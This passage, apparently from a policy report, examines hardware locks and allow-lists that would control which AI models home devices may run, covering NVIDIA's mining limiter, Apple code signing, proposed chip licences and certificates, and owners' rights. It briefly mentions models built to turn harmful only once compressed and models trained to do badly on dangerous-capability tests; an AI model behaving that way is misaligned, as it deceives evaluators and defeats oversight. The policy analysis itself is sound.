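| Closed appliance, such as a heart monitor | Unnecessary | Suitable, because it runs a few programs that rarely change |
| Phone | Unreliable | Workable, because most owners already get their programs from a store |
| General-purpose computer | Unreliable | Possible, but owners could no longer write or install programs freely |

On a phone, the store would also have to check what its approved apps do, since an app that opens any weight file would defeat the purpose of the rule. Web browsers are another gap because they run programs from web pages that the phone's vendor has never seen, and some pages already run small language models this way. Preventing this would mean restricting the browser, which most owners would notice much more than a missing model.

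### NVIDIA's mining limiter

The clearest precedent for the first option is NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, which halved the speed of Ethereum mining. Wuebbling (2021) announced it for the company in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* and acknowledged that the chips are programmable and that users constantly find new uses for them.

Ethereum mining was a very easy target for a vendor because the algorithm was public and every Ethereum miner used it. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* notes that NVIDIA's limiter ignored mining with other kinds of algorithm. An NVIDIA spokesman promised that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

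The first card with the limiter went on sale on 25 February 2021. Less than three weeks later, NVIDIA itself published the faulty test driver mentioned earlier. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, the company could not undo the mistake because the driver carried a genuine NVIDIA signature that the cards accepted, it had no expiry date, and many people already had copies. The damage was limited because some of the other checks still worked and the driver ran only on Windows, while large miners preferred Linux.

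NVIDIA revised the limiter twice, and by the end of 2021 mining programs had recovered part of the lost speed. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reports that on 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on some cards. Soon afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, miners could get at least 90% of full speed from every limited card in the series. The limiter had held for a little over 14 months, though it became less effective over that time.

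The limiter did not have to hold much longer, because Ethereum stopped using graphics cards for mining on 15 September 2022, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports, based on one owner's test, that NVIDIA apparently dropped the limiter from its drivers the following month without announcing it.

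The limiter probably cost miners some money, though some of them called it pointless. Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around \$5 a day in March 2021. If that had lasted, losing half of it for 14 months would have cost a miner over \$1,000 per card, about three times the card's launch price of \$329. The real loss was smaller, because miners could recover some of the speed and their returns later fell.

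Unapproved language models would be harder for a limiter to recognise, because approved models do the same arithmetic and developers release new models every month, in many designs. NVIDIA has since used a cap for the Chinese market that avoids both problems by applying to every model. TechNode (2025) reports that the RTX 5090D has as many processing cores and as much memory as the ordinary RTX 5090 but 29% less AI performance. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* repeats a forum user's unconfirmed claim that the card also locks itself within seconds of starting certain workloads.

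### Apple's code signing

Apple took the other option. Since opening its App Store in 2008, it has allowed iPhones to run only apps with a signature it accepts.

People have broken this lock many times. Hobbyists got round the restrictions on the first iPhone within weeks of its release in 2007. For more than a decade afterwards, they published a jailbreak (software that lets owners run unapproved programs) for almost every major version of the operating system. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones introduced between 2011 and 2017. Apple had permanently written that code into the chips, so no update could repair it. Newer phones have held much better, and in 2025 there was no public jailbreak for a new iPhone running Apple's current software.

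Individual versions of the lock often lasted only weeks or months, but for 18 years Apple has still decided which apps nearly all iPhones run. Apple's lock has had several advantages over NVIDIA's limiter. An iPhone blocks any program Apple hasn't approved, so it doesn't have to recognise forbidden ones. Apple also soon stops approving old versions of the operating system for installation, so owners who update usually cannot go back to one with a known flaw, whereas NVIDIA's cards went on accepting the faulty driver.

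The two companies' customers also wanted different things. Miners earned money every day from a faster card, so software companies had a good reason to keep looking for ways around the lock. Most iPhone owners never wanted to run unapproved programs, and Apple lets people who write their own apps install them on their own phones, though apps installed with a free account stop working after seven days. A lock on models would probably fall between these cases, because many people who buy a machine for local AI want to choose the model.

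Apple's record is limited evidence of how well a lock on models would hold. Apple checks programs, and approved iPhone apps already run open-weight models that it did not select. The record also comes mostly from a time when finding a serious flaw took scarce experts a long time. As described earlier, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox repairs into working attacks for about \$1,000 each. Vendors can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but the repairs only reach devices that vendors can still update, and owners who want to keep a workaround will decline the update.

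### Machines outside the lock

Suppose that a vendor builds a lock that nobody can break. It would still apply only to the machines that contain it.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are producing more and more chips without such controls, so every year of delay adds to the number of uncontrolled chips. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. A lock on home computers would spread slowly too. If a vendor needs two years to develop one, its computers last six years, and owners replace them at a steady rate, half of the brand's machines would have the lock five years after the vendor decides to develop it. If the brand has a fifth of the market, that is 10% of all machines.

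Customers could avoid the lock by switching to a brand without it. O'Gara and colleagues observe that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all started designing AI chips, so the number of companies that would have to cooperate is growing. Any vendor that stayed out could advertise that its machines were unlocked. Older unlocked machines would presumably also sell for more second-hand.

Rented computers are the largest gap, because even a locked device can use them. A phone locked against running Gemma can still send a question to a server that runs it and show the answer, since only ordinary text passes between them. If the server is abroad, the phone owner's government may have no power over it. Ansari notes a similar weakness in US export controls on chips, which do not themselves stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. *How to Catch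 a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements and finds that only one would restrict access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement.

### When cost and delay are enough

Supporters of hardware controls can reply that an imperfect lock may be enough if it makes an attack cost more than it is worth, or delays it until it no longer matters. Whether that is true depends on the harm the lock is meant to prevent.

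A lock can deter dishonest resellers by making tampering cost more than it earns. If a reseller could earn \$50 per machine by installing an altered model, but getting past the lock took \$200 of skilled work per machine, nobody would do it for profit. The reseller would also have to repackage the machine so that it looked new. For the same reasons, a modest lock would be enough to protect a hospital's monitors from most tampering during delivery, as long as each device has its own secrets. Someone who wants to sabotage a particular buyer might still pay to get past the lock.

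Delay is most useful when an attack loses value over time. Miners lost income every day that the limiter worked, and an attack on a known software flaw stops working once people install the fix. Delaying criminals by a few weeks could prevent real damage, but renting a server takes minutes, so a lock on personal devices would delay very few of them. Z.ai probably helped defenders more by withholding the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, because outsiders could not run the model themselves on any hardware during that time.

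In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose slowing AI inside the chip to give investigators more time. When they simulated an NVIDIA A100 chip and restricted parts of its memory system, the speed of some AI calculations fell by up to 80%. They expect that users would then have to wait longer or switch to a weaker model. They leave the detection of dangerous behaviour to others and assume that nobody can alter the chip.

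An 80% cut would slow the mini PC described at the start from 15 tokens a second to 3, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 11 minutes instead of about two. This would seriously hamper a hacking agent that has to react to defenders in real time. It would hardly hinder somebody who wants instructions for making a dangerous virus, because they can leave the machine running overnight. For biological weapons, one patient person with one working machine may be enough, so a lock that stops most people does not remove much of the danger.

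Abusive imagery is a more mixed case. There are many offenders, and most are probably not hardware experts, so even a weak lock could reduce the number of images made until somebody published a workaround. The least skilled offenders could then download the workaround, and new images would stay in circulation even if the vendor later repaired the lock.

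## How would a publicly mandated allow-list work?

Most of the locks described so far protect a vendor's business, even when their designers also mention safety. A government could instead require a lock to protect the public and let a public body decide what may run. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several systems of this kind, but most control how much computing a chip does or where it does it, regardless of which model it runs.

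### Safety certificates for models

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, makes the most direct proposal. A GPU would not load a model's weights unless the model had a certificate showing that it met a safety standard. The post's main concern is cyberattacks with open-weight models, because nobody monitors how people use them. It describes the chip as a good place to enforce the standard because large models need GPUs, which are scarce.

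The idea comes from website certificates. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it checks a certificate signed by an organisation it trusts, such as Let's Encrypt. A basic web certificate shows only that whoever runs the site controls its address, so fraudulent sites have them too. A computer can verify that control in seconds, whereas a safety certificate would require a judgement about what a model might do, whoever used it. Browser users can also click past most warnings or add their own certifier, but the proposal gives GPU owners no such override.

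The author acknowledges that nobody has settled who would issue the certificates, and that how to establish that a model is safe is still an open research problem. The author suggests checking instead that a model is unaltered, on the assumption that developers generally publish models with decent safeguards. The author recognises that this would stop researchers and hobbyists from running harmless variants. A possible concession is to apply the rule only to models at or above ASL-3, a level at which Anthropic requires stronger safeguards because a model might help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. The author also asks why NVIDIA would agree to limit what its customers can run.

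The check would go into CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running general calculations on its GPUs. New GPUs need recent versions of CUDA, so the author expects future large models would run efficiently only on machines with the check. This argument is stronger for data centres than for homes. A model with 27 billion parameters fits on some graphics cards that people already own, with software they already have, and Apple's current computers do not use CUDA. CUDA would also need a way to detect when a program is loading a model. One commenter suggests building the check into the chip. The author's proof of concept uses the trusted execution environment (TEE) in AMD processors because CUDA's source code is closed.

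### Rules enforced beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research funder ARIA, proposes a much more elaborate system. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which would handle everything going into or out of the chip. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys.

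Owners could use the guarantee processor only to prove facts about their work, such as how much computation went into a model. It could also enforce rules, which the holders of the right keys could change by sending a signed update. The key holder might be the owner alone or a large group of governments. To make owners install new rules, the device could stop working after, say, three months without an update.

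One possible rule sets conditions on how people deploy large models:

1. While a model is training, each guarantee processor counts the operations and attaches a signed receipt to its results.
2. The devices add up the receipts to establish how much computation the finished model took.
3. If the total exceeds a limit, the weights can leave only in encrypted form, and only approved devices of the same kind can decrypt them.
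4. Those devices run the model only with specified safeguards, such as a filter on users' requests.

This rule is tied to the model, like the locks on models described at the start. It would not affect someone who downloads Gemma, because Google publishes the weights unencrypted.

The design also supports a real allow-list. Authorities could sign a particular model, with particular safeguards, as "safe", and devices would then always run it, even without a current licence for general computing. Petrie and colleagues imagine authorities signing most popular models this way. Most chips that only run finished models could then operate without a licence, and people would apply for one mainly to develop new models. An unlicensed chip could run only signed models and other signed programs. Petrie and colleagues warn that permanent approval is risky, because a model's dangers may become clear long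 after its release.

The example machine would probably be exempt from these rules, because Petrie and colleagues suggest leaving small groups of chips free to run anything. They call restrictions on small-scale computing "largely futile" because bad actors can always find some unrestricted hardware. They are confident that some version of the system is feasible but expect the work to take several years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the same series (2025), adds that states would also need non-technical reasons to trust the devices.

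### Chips that stop without a licence

Other proposals require the chip to have a current licence. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) described a security module that would disable a chip unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The proposal was mainly for data-centre chips, but the report suggested that limited controls on consumer GPUs might be useful if governments ever restricted exports of those too.

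Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to make such a licence very hard to bypass. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would be scattered through the chip. Each would control something the chip cannot work without, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that routes data. The cycle has five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the usage allowance in every block is zero.
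2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, and the owner passes these numbers to whoever issues the licences.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for each number and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks its licence against a public key built permanently into the circuit, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip until another licence arrives.

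Suppose a block controls a circuit that performs a billion operations a second. A licence for 43 trillion operations would last about 12 hours of continuous use. The owner could not reuse the licence the next day, because the block would have generated a new random number. The issuer can disable the circuit by no longer issuing licences, so it doesn't need to send an "off" signal, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip.

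The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. Issuing the licences would be more demanding. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, so the issuer could not keep the signing keys locked in a vault. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys. He also proposes that the issuer keep backups in different places, because the chips would stop permanently if somebody destroyed every copy.

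Like the offline licence described at the start, this licence does not depend on which model the chip runs. Petrie leaves open who would decide on licences, but suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement. The aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so one enthusiast with an unlocked chip would hardly matter.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, add the model's identity to the licence. Their licence has four parts:

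$$L = (\text{model identity},\ \text{compute budget},\ \text{time window},\ \text{policy})$$

They want communities to control AI agents that affect them, such as one that allocates electricity in a town. In each period, people who benefit from the agent contribute units of a special currency to keep it running, and people it harms contribute to stop it. If the contributions on one side are $c_1, c_2, \dots$, that side's strength is

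$$S = \left(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots\right)^2$$

The formula favours the side with more people. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each have a strength of $(5 \times 2)^2 = 100$, while one objector who contributes 36 units has a strength of only 36, even though the supporters contributed just 20 units in total. If the supporters lead by a set margin, the authority signs the licence. The chip then measures the agent's computing offline and stops when the budget or time runs out. Outside experts set a safety limit that no vote can raise.

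Chandra and colleagues rely on attestation to report which model ran, but do not explain how the chip would recognise and refuse a different one. They also say their system does not suit consumer chatbots or personal assistants. A personal assistant serves one person, so there is no community to vote on it.

| Proposal | Chips covered | What is checked | Who holds the signing key | Maturity | Model allow-list? |
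|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU certificates | NVIDIA GPUs with new versions of CUDA | The model's certificate | Undecided | Forum post, with a proof of concept on AMD processors | Yes |
| Flexible guarantees | New AI chips, mainly in data centres | Whatever the current rules require | Anyone from the owner to a group of states | Design study | Only if the rules say so |
| Operating licence (CNAS) | Data-centre chips | A current licence and up-to-date firmware | The manufacturer or a regulator | Estimated in 2024 to need 18 months to 4 years of work | No, it controls whether the chip works |
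| Embedded off-switch | New AI accelerators | A fresh licence for each block | Undecided, perhaps regulators or several countries | Paper design | No, it controls the amount of computing |
| Licence naming a model | Chips that run a community's agent | Budget and time, with the model's identity from attestation | Community representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent | Mathematical model | Partly |

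Only the GPU certificates are clearly meant to stop a private owner from running an uncertified model at home. The more developed proposals mostly concern data centres, where a few buyers have most of the computing power.

### When an owner alters a certified model

Suppose a country adopts GPU certificates and Gemma 4 31B has one. The owner of the example machine compresses the model to 4 bits to make it faster, then fine-tunes it on old work emails so it can draft replies. Each step changes the hash, so the certificate no longer matches.

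The simplest response is to refuse the altered model. This would stop people from removing a model's trained refusals and running the result, which is what worries the forum author. But it would also block a model trained on emails, because a hash does not distinguish between the two kinds of alteration. Compression is easier to accommodate, because Google could have its own 4-bit version certified. If the owner used a standard tool that always produces the same output, the certifier could also repeat the compression and compare hashes. Even this would not be completely safe, because researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful when compressed.

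Recertifying each altered model would be fairer to the owner but a lot of work. If only 1% of the two million models on Hugging Face needed a certificate and each took an examiner one day, one person would need about 90 years. Automated tests would be much faster, but the owner would have to hand over a model that may have memorised private emails. The guarantee processor could help by running the certifier's secret test on the owner's machine and reporting only the result. Petrie and colleagues mention a working prototype of this kind of private test. They also say that stopping people from training models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities is a very difficult open problem.

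The third option is to exempt models below a capability threshold, as the forum author suggests. But a device cannot measure how dangerous a model is, so it needs a default for models it does not recognise. If it runs them, the rule is as easy to evade as a block-list. If it blocks them, the exemption achieves little, because every harmless model needs a certificate that it is below the threshold.

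A device could at least roughly measure a model's size. A limit of 100 billion parameters would exempt every version of Gemma 4 31B and still cover the much larger GLM-5.3. But small models keep improving. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. If a model on a cheap home computer can now roughly match the best closed models of late 2025, some models under the size limit may already be near or above ASL-3 in ability.

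| Rule | Owner compresses the model | Owner fine-tunes it on emails | Attacker removes its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse altered models | Blocked, unless somebody has certified that exact version | Blocked | Blocked |
| Certify again | Allowed after a routine check | Allowed after a delay and perhaps some loss of privacy | Blocked if the tests work |
| Exempt small models | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

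Exempting small models is the best rule for owners, but the allow-list would then not cover the models that most people can run at home. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds a similar gap in controls on models after training. Fifteen of the twenty types of control it assesses rely on technology already in commercial use. However, fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, and the paper treats consumer hardware as a limit on what its ratings cover.

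### Can anyone certify that a model is safe?

The forum proposal avoids this problem by assuming that original models have reasonable safeguards. GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, described earlier, are evidence against that assumption. A check for alterations would certify such a model even though it helps attackers without being altered.

The certifier could refuse to certify GLM-5.3 in any form. The certificate would then limit how capable an approved model could be, and defenders would lose the model along with attackers. Supporters could fairly reply that regulators approve medicines without proving them harmless, and that a certificate need only mean that a model passed the best available tests. This is a good answer for accidental harm but a weaker one for deliberate misuse, because someone who intends harm will look for whatever the tests missed.

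The certifier would also have to keep up with new models. Signing a certificate takes no time, and devices could accept it without new firmware, but assessing the model first might take weeks or months. A three-month assessment would roughly double the best open-weight model's current lag behind closed ones. Petrie and colleagues hope that AI programming assistants will make it cheaper to keep checks up to date, and their rules could change quickly through updates. A certifier could also start with the few dozen models that most people use. People who wanted other models would have to wait or apply for a licence.

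Certificates would also be difficult to withdraw. Web certificates expire within months, so a bad one does not last long. If model certificates expired too, owners could lose a model they relied on because nobody renewed its certificate. Without expiry, a machine that never went online could keep running a model indefinitely after its certificate was withdrawn.

### Facts about a model and harm from its use

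Even a perfect check of the model would not show what somebody does with the answers. Petrie and colleagues give the example of looking for flaws in a computer system, where the computation is the same whether the person wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. In Chandra and colleagues' design, attestation supplies facts, such as which model ran and how much computing it used, while people decide whether it did harm.

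Supporters reply that a device could require a safety filter to run alongside the model, which would give local models some of the protection that closed services have. The filter would still have to guess at intentions, as filters on closed services do, and nobody could ban the user or study failed attempts unless the device sent reports. Supporters also suggest combining hardware with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, as Petrie and colleagues recommend. Chandra and colleagues would let people challenge and appeal against a finding of harm, and would make the company running the agent pay from a deposit if the finding stood. The Petrie and Chandra proposals suit companies with premises and money at stake, but are much harder to apply to a person with a computer at home.

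### Who would hold the key?

Chandra and colleagues write that whoever holds the trusted signing key "is the governance authority". Under a mandatory allow-list, the keyholder would decide which models millions of people could run on their own computers, and might refuse a model for reasons unrelated to safety. The forum author points out that most of the best open-weight models come from China, so a US certifier would often be judging a rival country's products.

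The government could also introduce the power for a narrow purpose and expand it later. CNAS presents this flexibility as an advantage, saying that governments could require the security features now and start using them later in response to new threats. An owner might see the same feature as a restriction built in before there is a reason to use it.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They offer several safeguards:

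- Several major states would have to approve every rule, so no government could easily use the system for its own political ends.
- The devices could verify claims without blocking anything, which would give governments no new power to coerce people.
- A basic set of permissions could remain in force whatever happened, like a bill of rights.

They also argue that governments will insist on some kind of control if AI proves as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that their system would be more private and open than the alternatives.

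Requiring several signatures protects against a single corrupt official or a stolen key. It helps less if the governments agree, and a national law on home computers might involve only one government. The original plan for flexible guarantees would have written limits on future rules into the hardware, so that nobody could later add, for instance, a duty to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this is probably not feasible in early versions, so for the first years at least, owners would have to trust the key holders to restrain themselves.

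### Screening synthetic DNA

Governments have started to require similar checks on other technologies. DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, and many laboratories now have benchtop machines that make it on site. Someone could use either to build a dangerous virus, so companies have screened orders voluntarily for years. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds that much of the industry supports requiring screening by law, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

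*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on an article in *Science*, describes a policy that the US government issued on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must check who their customers are and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The government will phase this in over 340 days, so it should be fully in force by October 2027.

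Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that suppliers have to screen only sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the units of DNA), so an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy covers only new machines and just encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones. NIST must do much of the work without enough funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend screening to people without federal funding.

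Screening still has advantages over a model allow-list. Screeners look for known dangerous sequences, and a supplier can question a suspicious customer before shipping anything. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set 2030 targets for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of providers to screen, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want ordinary customers to get material cheaply and easily, and attackers to remain unsure which providers might let an order through. An allow-list on a home computer would not create the same uncertainty, because attackers could privately try as many models as they liked.

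DNA screening might also reduce the biological risk from AI more directly than restricting which models can run. Someone who gets instructions from a model still needs to obtain the DNA, and screening applies whichever model or computer they used.

### Blocking guns on 3D printers

New York and California have passed laws aimed at 3D printers that can make gun parts. The Associated Press describes the New York law, signed in May 2026, as the first of its kind (Lieb, 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*). A printer would compare each design with a library of gun parts and refuse anything too similar. The requirement would begin in 2029 at the earliest, and later if a panel of experts decides that the technology is not ready.

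California's governor approved a similar law on 26 September. *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, as saying that it stops untraceable guns "at the source". But the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), imposes no duty on manufacturers yet. ASTM International, a private standards body, must first publish a standard showing that blocking is technologically feasible. The state then has two years to write its rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If ASTM published a standard by July 2027 and the state took the full two years, the ban would begin in mid-2030. If there is still no standard on 1 July 2029, the state can stop checking for one.

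Earlier drafts were much stricter. They included fixed dates, a state list of approved printers, and a new crime of disabling the technology in order to make guns (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026). Lawmakers removed all three. People can keep using the printers they have (Morales, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, 2026). But the ban on sales has no general exception for used machines, so owners might eventually be unable to resell an old printer in California unless the state adds such an exception.

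People disagree about whether the technology can work. A manager at Physna, which makes shape-comparison software, told Lieb that the method is mature. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, says reliable detection is impossible because harmless objects can have the same shapes as gun parts, and predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard. Physna could profit from the laws and Stevenson writes for the 3D-printing trade, so neither is neutral. Software can probably catch exact copies of well-known designs, but redesigned parts are much harder to detect. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in the same Associated Press story that a filter might confuse an S-shaped wall hanger with a part that turns a rifle into a machine gun. Mir and Braun (2026), in *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance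 Scheme*, also object to the risks to privacy and free speech.

The DNA and printer rules are both block-lists. Suppliers screen for dangerous sequences and printers would check for gun parts, but people remain free to make anything else, including designs nobody has seen before. A printer that made only approved objects would be useless to many of its owners. A model allow-list would apply that stricter rule to AI, even though a general-purpose model is harder to classify as dangerous than a virus or a machine-gun part.

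## What rights do owners have to run their own models?

Suppose the vendor of the example machine has locked it to the vendor's own models, although no law requires the lock, and the owner wants to run Gemma. This raises the moral question of how much control a vendor should keep over a machine it has sold. Whether the owner may legally break the lock depends on the device and the country.

### The vendor's case

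Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues justify their locks with reasons that amount to an argument in four steps:

1. The vendor designed the hardware, perhaps around its own model.
2. The machine carries the vendor's name, so people blame the vendor for its answers.
3. Buyers rely on the vendor's assurances that the machine is safe.
4. A company that designs a product, takes the blame for it and vouches for it may limit what people do with it.

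The first three steps are often true, but the fourth is doubtful. A carmaker also designs the engine, suffers when its cars crash and advertises their safety, but few people think this entitles it to choose where the owner drives.

A more modest argument works better. Nobody has a right to make a company build a general-purpose computer, so a vendor may sell a machine that does only one thing. It may also take no responsibility for models it did not supply, by withdrawing support or by displaying a notice that somebody has replaced the original model. The notice would protect the vendor's reputation about as well as a lock would. It would do less for people who depend on the machine but never see its screen, and the third step is most convincing when such people exist.

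Some vendors have commercial reasons to side with owners. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips that run open-weight models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that the company organised a letter defending these models during a July dispute over limiting them in the United States.

### The owner's case

The simplest argument for owners is that they should control the machine because they paid for it, bear the loss if it breaks, and are legally responsible for anything done with it. This is a good argument against restrictions set by a vendor, but not against those set by a legislature, because owning something does not exempt anyone from the law.

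Owners can also argue that computers are valuable because they run programs their makers did not foresee. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, calls such technologies "generative" in his 2008 book *The Future of the Internet*. For example, in 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current AI boom, on two NVIDIA gaming cards. NVIDIA had opened its cards to general calculation five years earlier, but a list of approved programs drawn up in 2011 would not have included AlexNet. Zittrain also saw a weakness in the owner's position, which is that open computers let in viruses. He feared that frightened users would switch to locked appliances.

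In his widely cited talk *The Coming War on General Computation*, the novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that engineers do not know how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. He said they can only add software that spies on the owner. This fits the difficulty, described earlier, of telling a model from other programs.

Around 2002, the computer industry was promoting "trusted computing", which included security chips that could attest to a machine's software. In the GNU Project's *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing", arguing that the machine would systematically disobey its owner. Under the test he later proposed in *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, users must be able to replace any software that somebody else can replace, so code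 that only the vendor can update fails, while code that nobody can change passes.

### Replies from security engineers

In 2002, David Safford, a security researcher at IBM, replied to critics of trusted computing that the chips protected owners' keys from attackers and that owners could switch them off. Stallman came to agree in part, and in 2015 he added a note to his essay saying that the chips in PCs were not dangerous because companies had failed to use them for copy protection. He reversed this in 2022, when newer chips supported remote attestation and Google was using it on Android phones. Safford was right about what the chips did in 2002, but they can protect an outsider instead of the owner, and Stallman was right that they could later be used that way.

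Other security engineers think such locks make computers less safe. Schneier on Security's *Who Owns Your Computer?* warns that systems which let outsiders set rules on a machine "invite attackers to assume the role of the third party". In 2005, some Sony BMG music CDs secretly installed copy-protection software that hid any file whose name began with certain characters, and criminals soon used such names to hide their malware. A lock on models would create a similar opportunity, because anyone who stole the vendor's signing key could get a harmful model accepted as an approved one.

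But some owners want a lock. eve.gd's *Tied to the mast* (2014), a scholar's reply to Stallman, finds the blanket rejection of remote attestation "a little murkier" than his other principles. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A parent might want a computer that nobody in the house can switch to an unfiltered model. The example supports locks that owners choose, as Odysseus did, but owners don't usually choose a vendor's lock.

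### A medical device, a phone and a workstation

The vendor's case is strongest for a closed medical device such as a heart monitor. The hospital owns it, but the patient bears the risk if a technician installs a worse model. Doctorow (2012), in *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, raised this difficulty when he asked what owners owe to the people who use their computers. The patient's interest justifies having somebody competent approve a new model, but it does not show that this should be the manufacturer. A medical regulator would be more neutral, because the manufacturer earns money from servicing its own machines. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, quotes a repair company, Trimedx, that had to choose between the manufacturer's service "at inflated costs" and leaving a device out of use.

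A phone's owner is usually its only user and can accept the risk of running a bad model. The phone also holds other people's messages and photographs, but the vendor can protect those people by limiting what any app may read, whichever model the app contains. The vendor is therefore justified in locking out unauthorised models by default, since most owners will never want to remove the lock, but not in preventing owners from removing it.

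Vendors have almost no case for restricting which models run on a workstation sold for AI development. Their assurances concern speed and memory, and buyers want the machine for trying out models. A developer could hardly do any work on a machine with an allow-list, because every new version of a model would need approval.

### Does notice before purchase settle it?

A vendor can reply that it told buyers about the lock and that they could have bought something else. If the machine is labelled "runs only our models" and a rival sells an open one at a similar price, the buyer has little to complain about and may have paid less because of the restriction.

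The notice has to reach people, though. In an experiment that Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch published in 2018, 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child, and 98% missed the clause. More buyers would notice a short statement on the front of the box, but it would still not reach a second-hand buyer or a patient, and it could not list the future models that the vendor will refuse.

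Vendors can also change the rules after the sale. From 2006, Sony sold the PlayStation 3 with a feature for installing Linux, which researchers used to turn consoles into cheap scientific computers. In April 2010, Sony removed the feature in an update, citing security. Owners who refused the update could no longer play online. Sony eventually agreed to pay \$3.75 million to settle a class action. Notice before purchase would not have helped these owners, because they were told that the console could run Linux.

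If a government requires the lock on every machine, notice settles nothing, because buyers have no unlocked alternative.

### What a sale or a licence can bind

In the United States, a vendor cannot use its patents to control a device after selling it. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount on condition that customers used them only once, and fitted the cartridges with a chip to prevent refilling. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that the sale had ended Lexmark's patent rights in the cartridges, even though customers knew about the condition. Patent rights also end in the European Union once the holder has sold the product there.

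Lexmark could still sue its own customers for breach of contract, and so could the vendor of an AI computer. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so a second-hand buyer isn't bound by the original terms of sale. But each new user usually has to accept a licence for the machine's software. American courts mostly enforce such licences if the user had a fair chance to read them. In the EU, a standard term does not bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it puts them at a significant disadvantage. Businesses have no equivalent EU-wide protection, so NVIDIA's ban on using GeForce drivers in data centres is probably enforceable against most of the companies it targets.

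Breaking a licence term is not always copyright infringement, which carries heavier penalties. In 2010 a US appeals court held that World of Warcraft players who used bots against the game's terms had broken a contract but had not infringed copyright, because using a bot does not copy the game. A court would probably treat a term that forbids other companies' models the same way, and the vendor would then have to prove that it lost money. US law also generally prevents a vendor from making a consumer warranty depend on using a particular brand of product with the device, unless the vendor supplies that product free.

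### Breaking a lock in the United States

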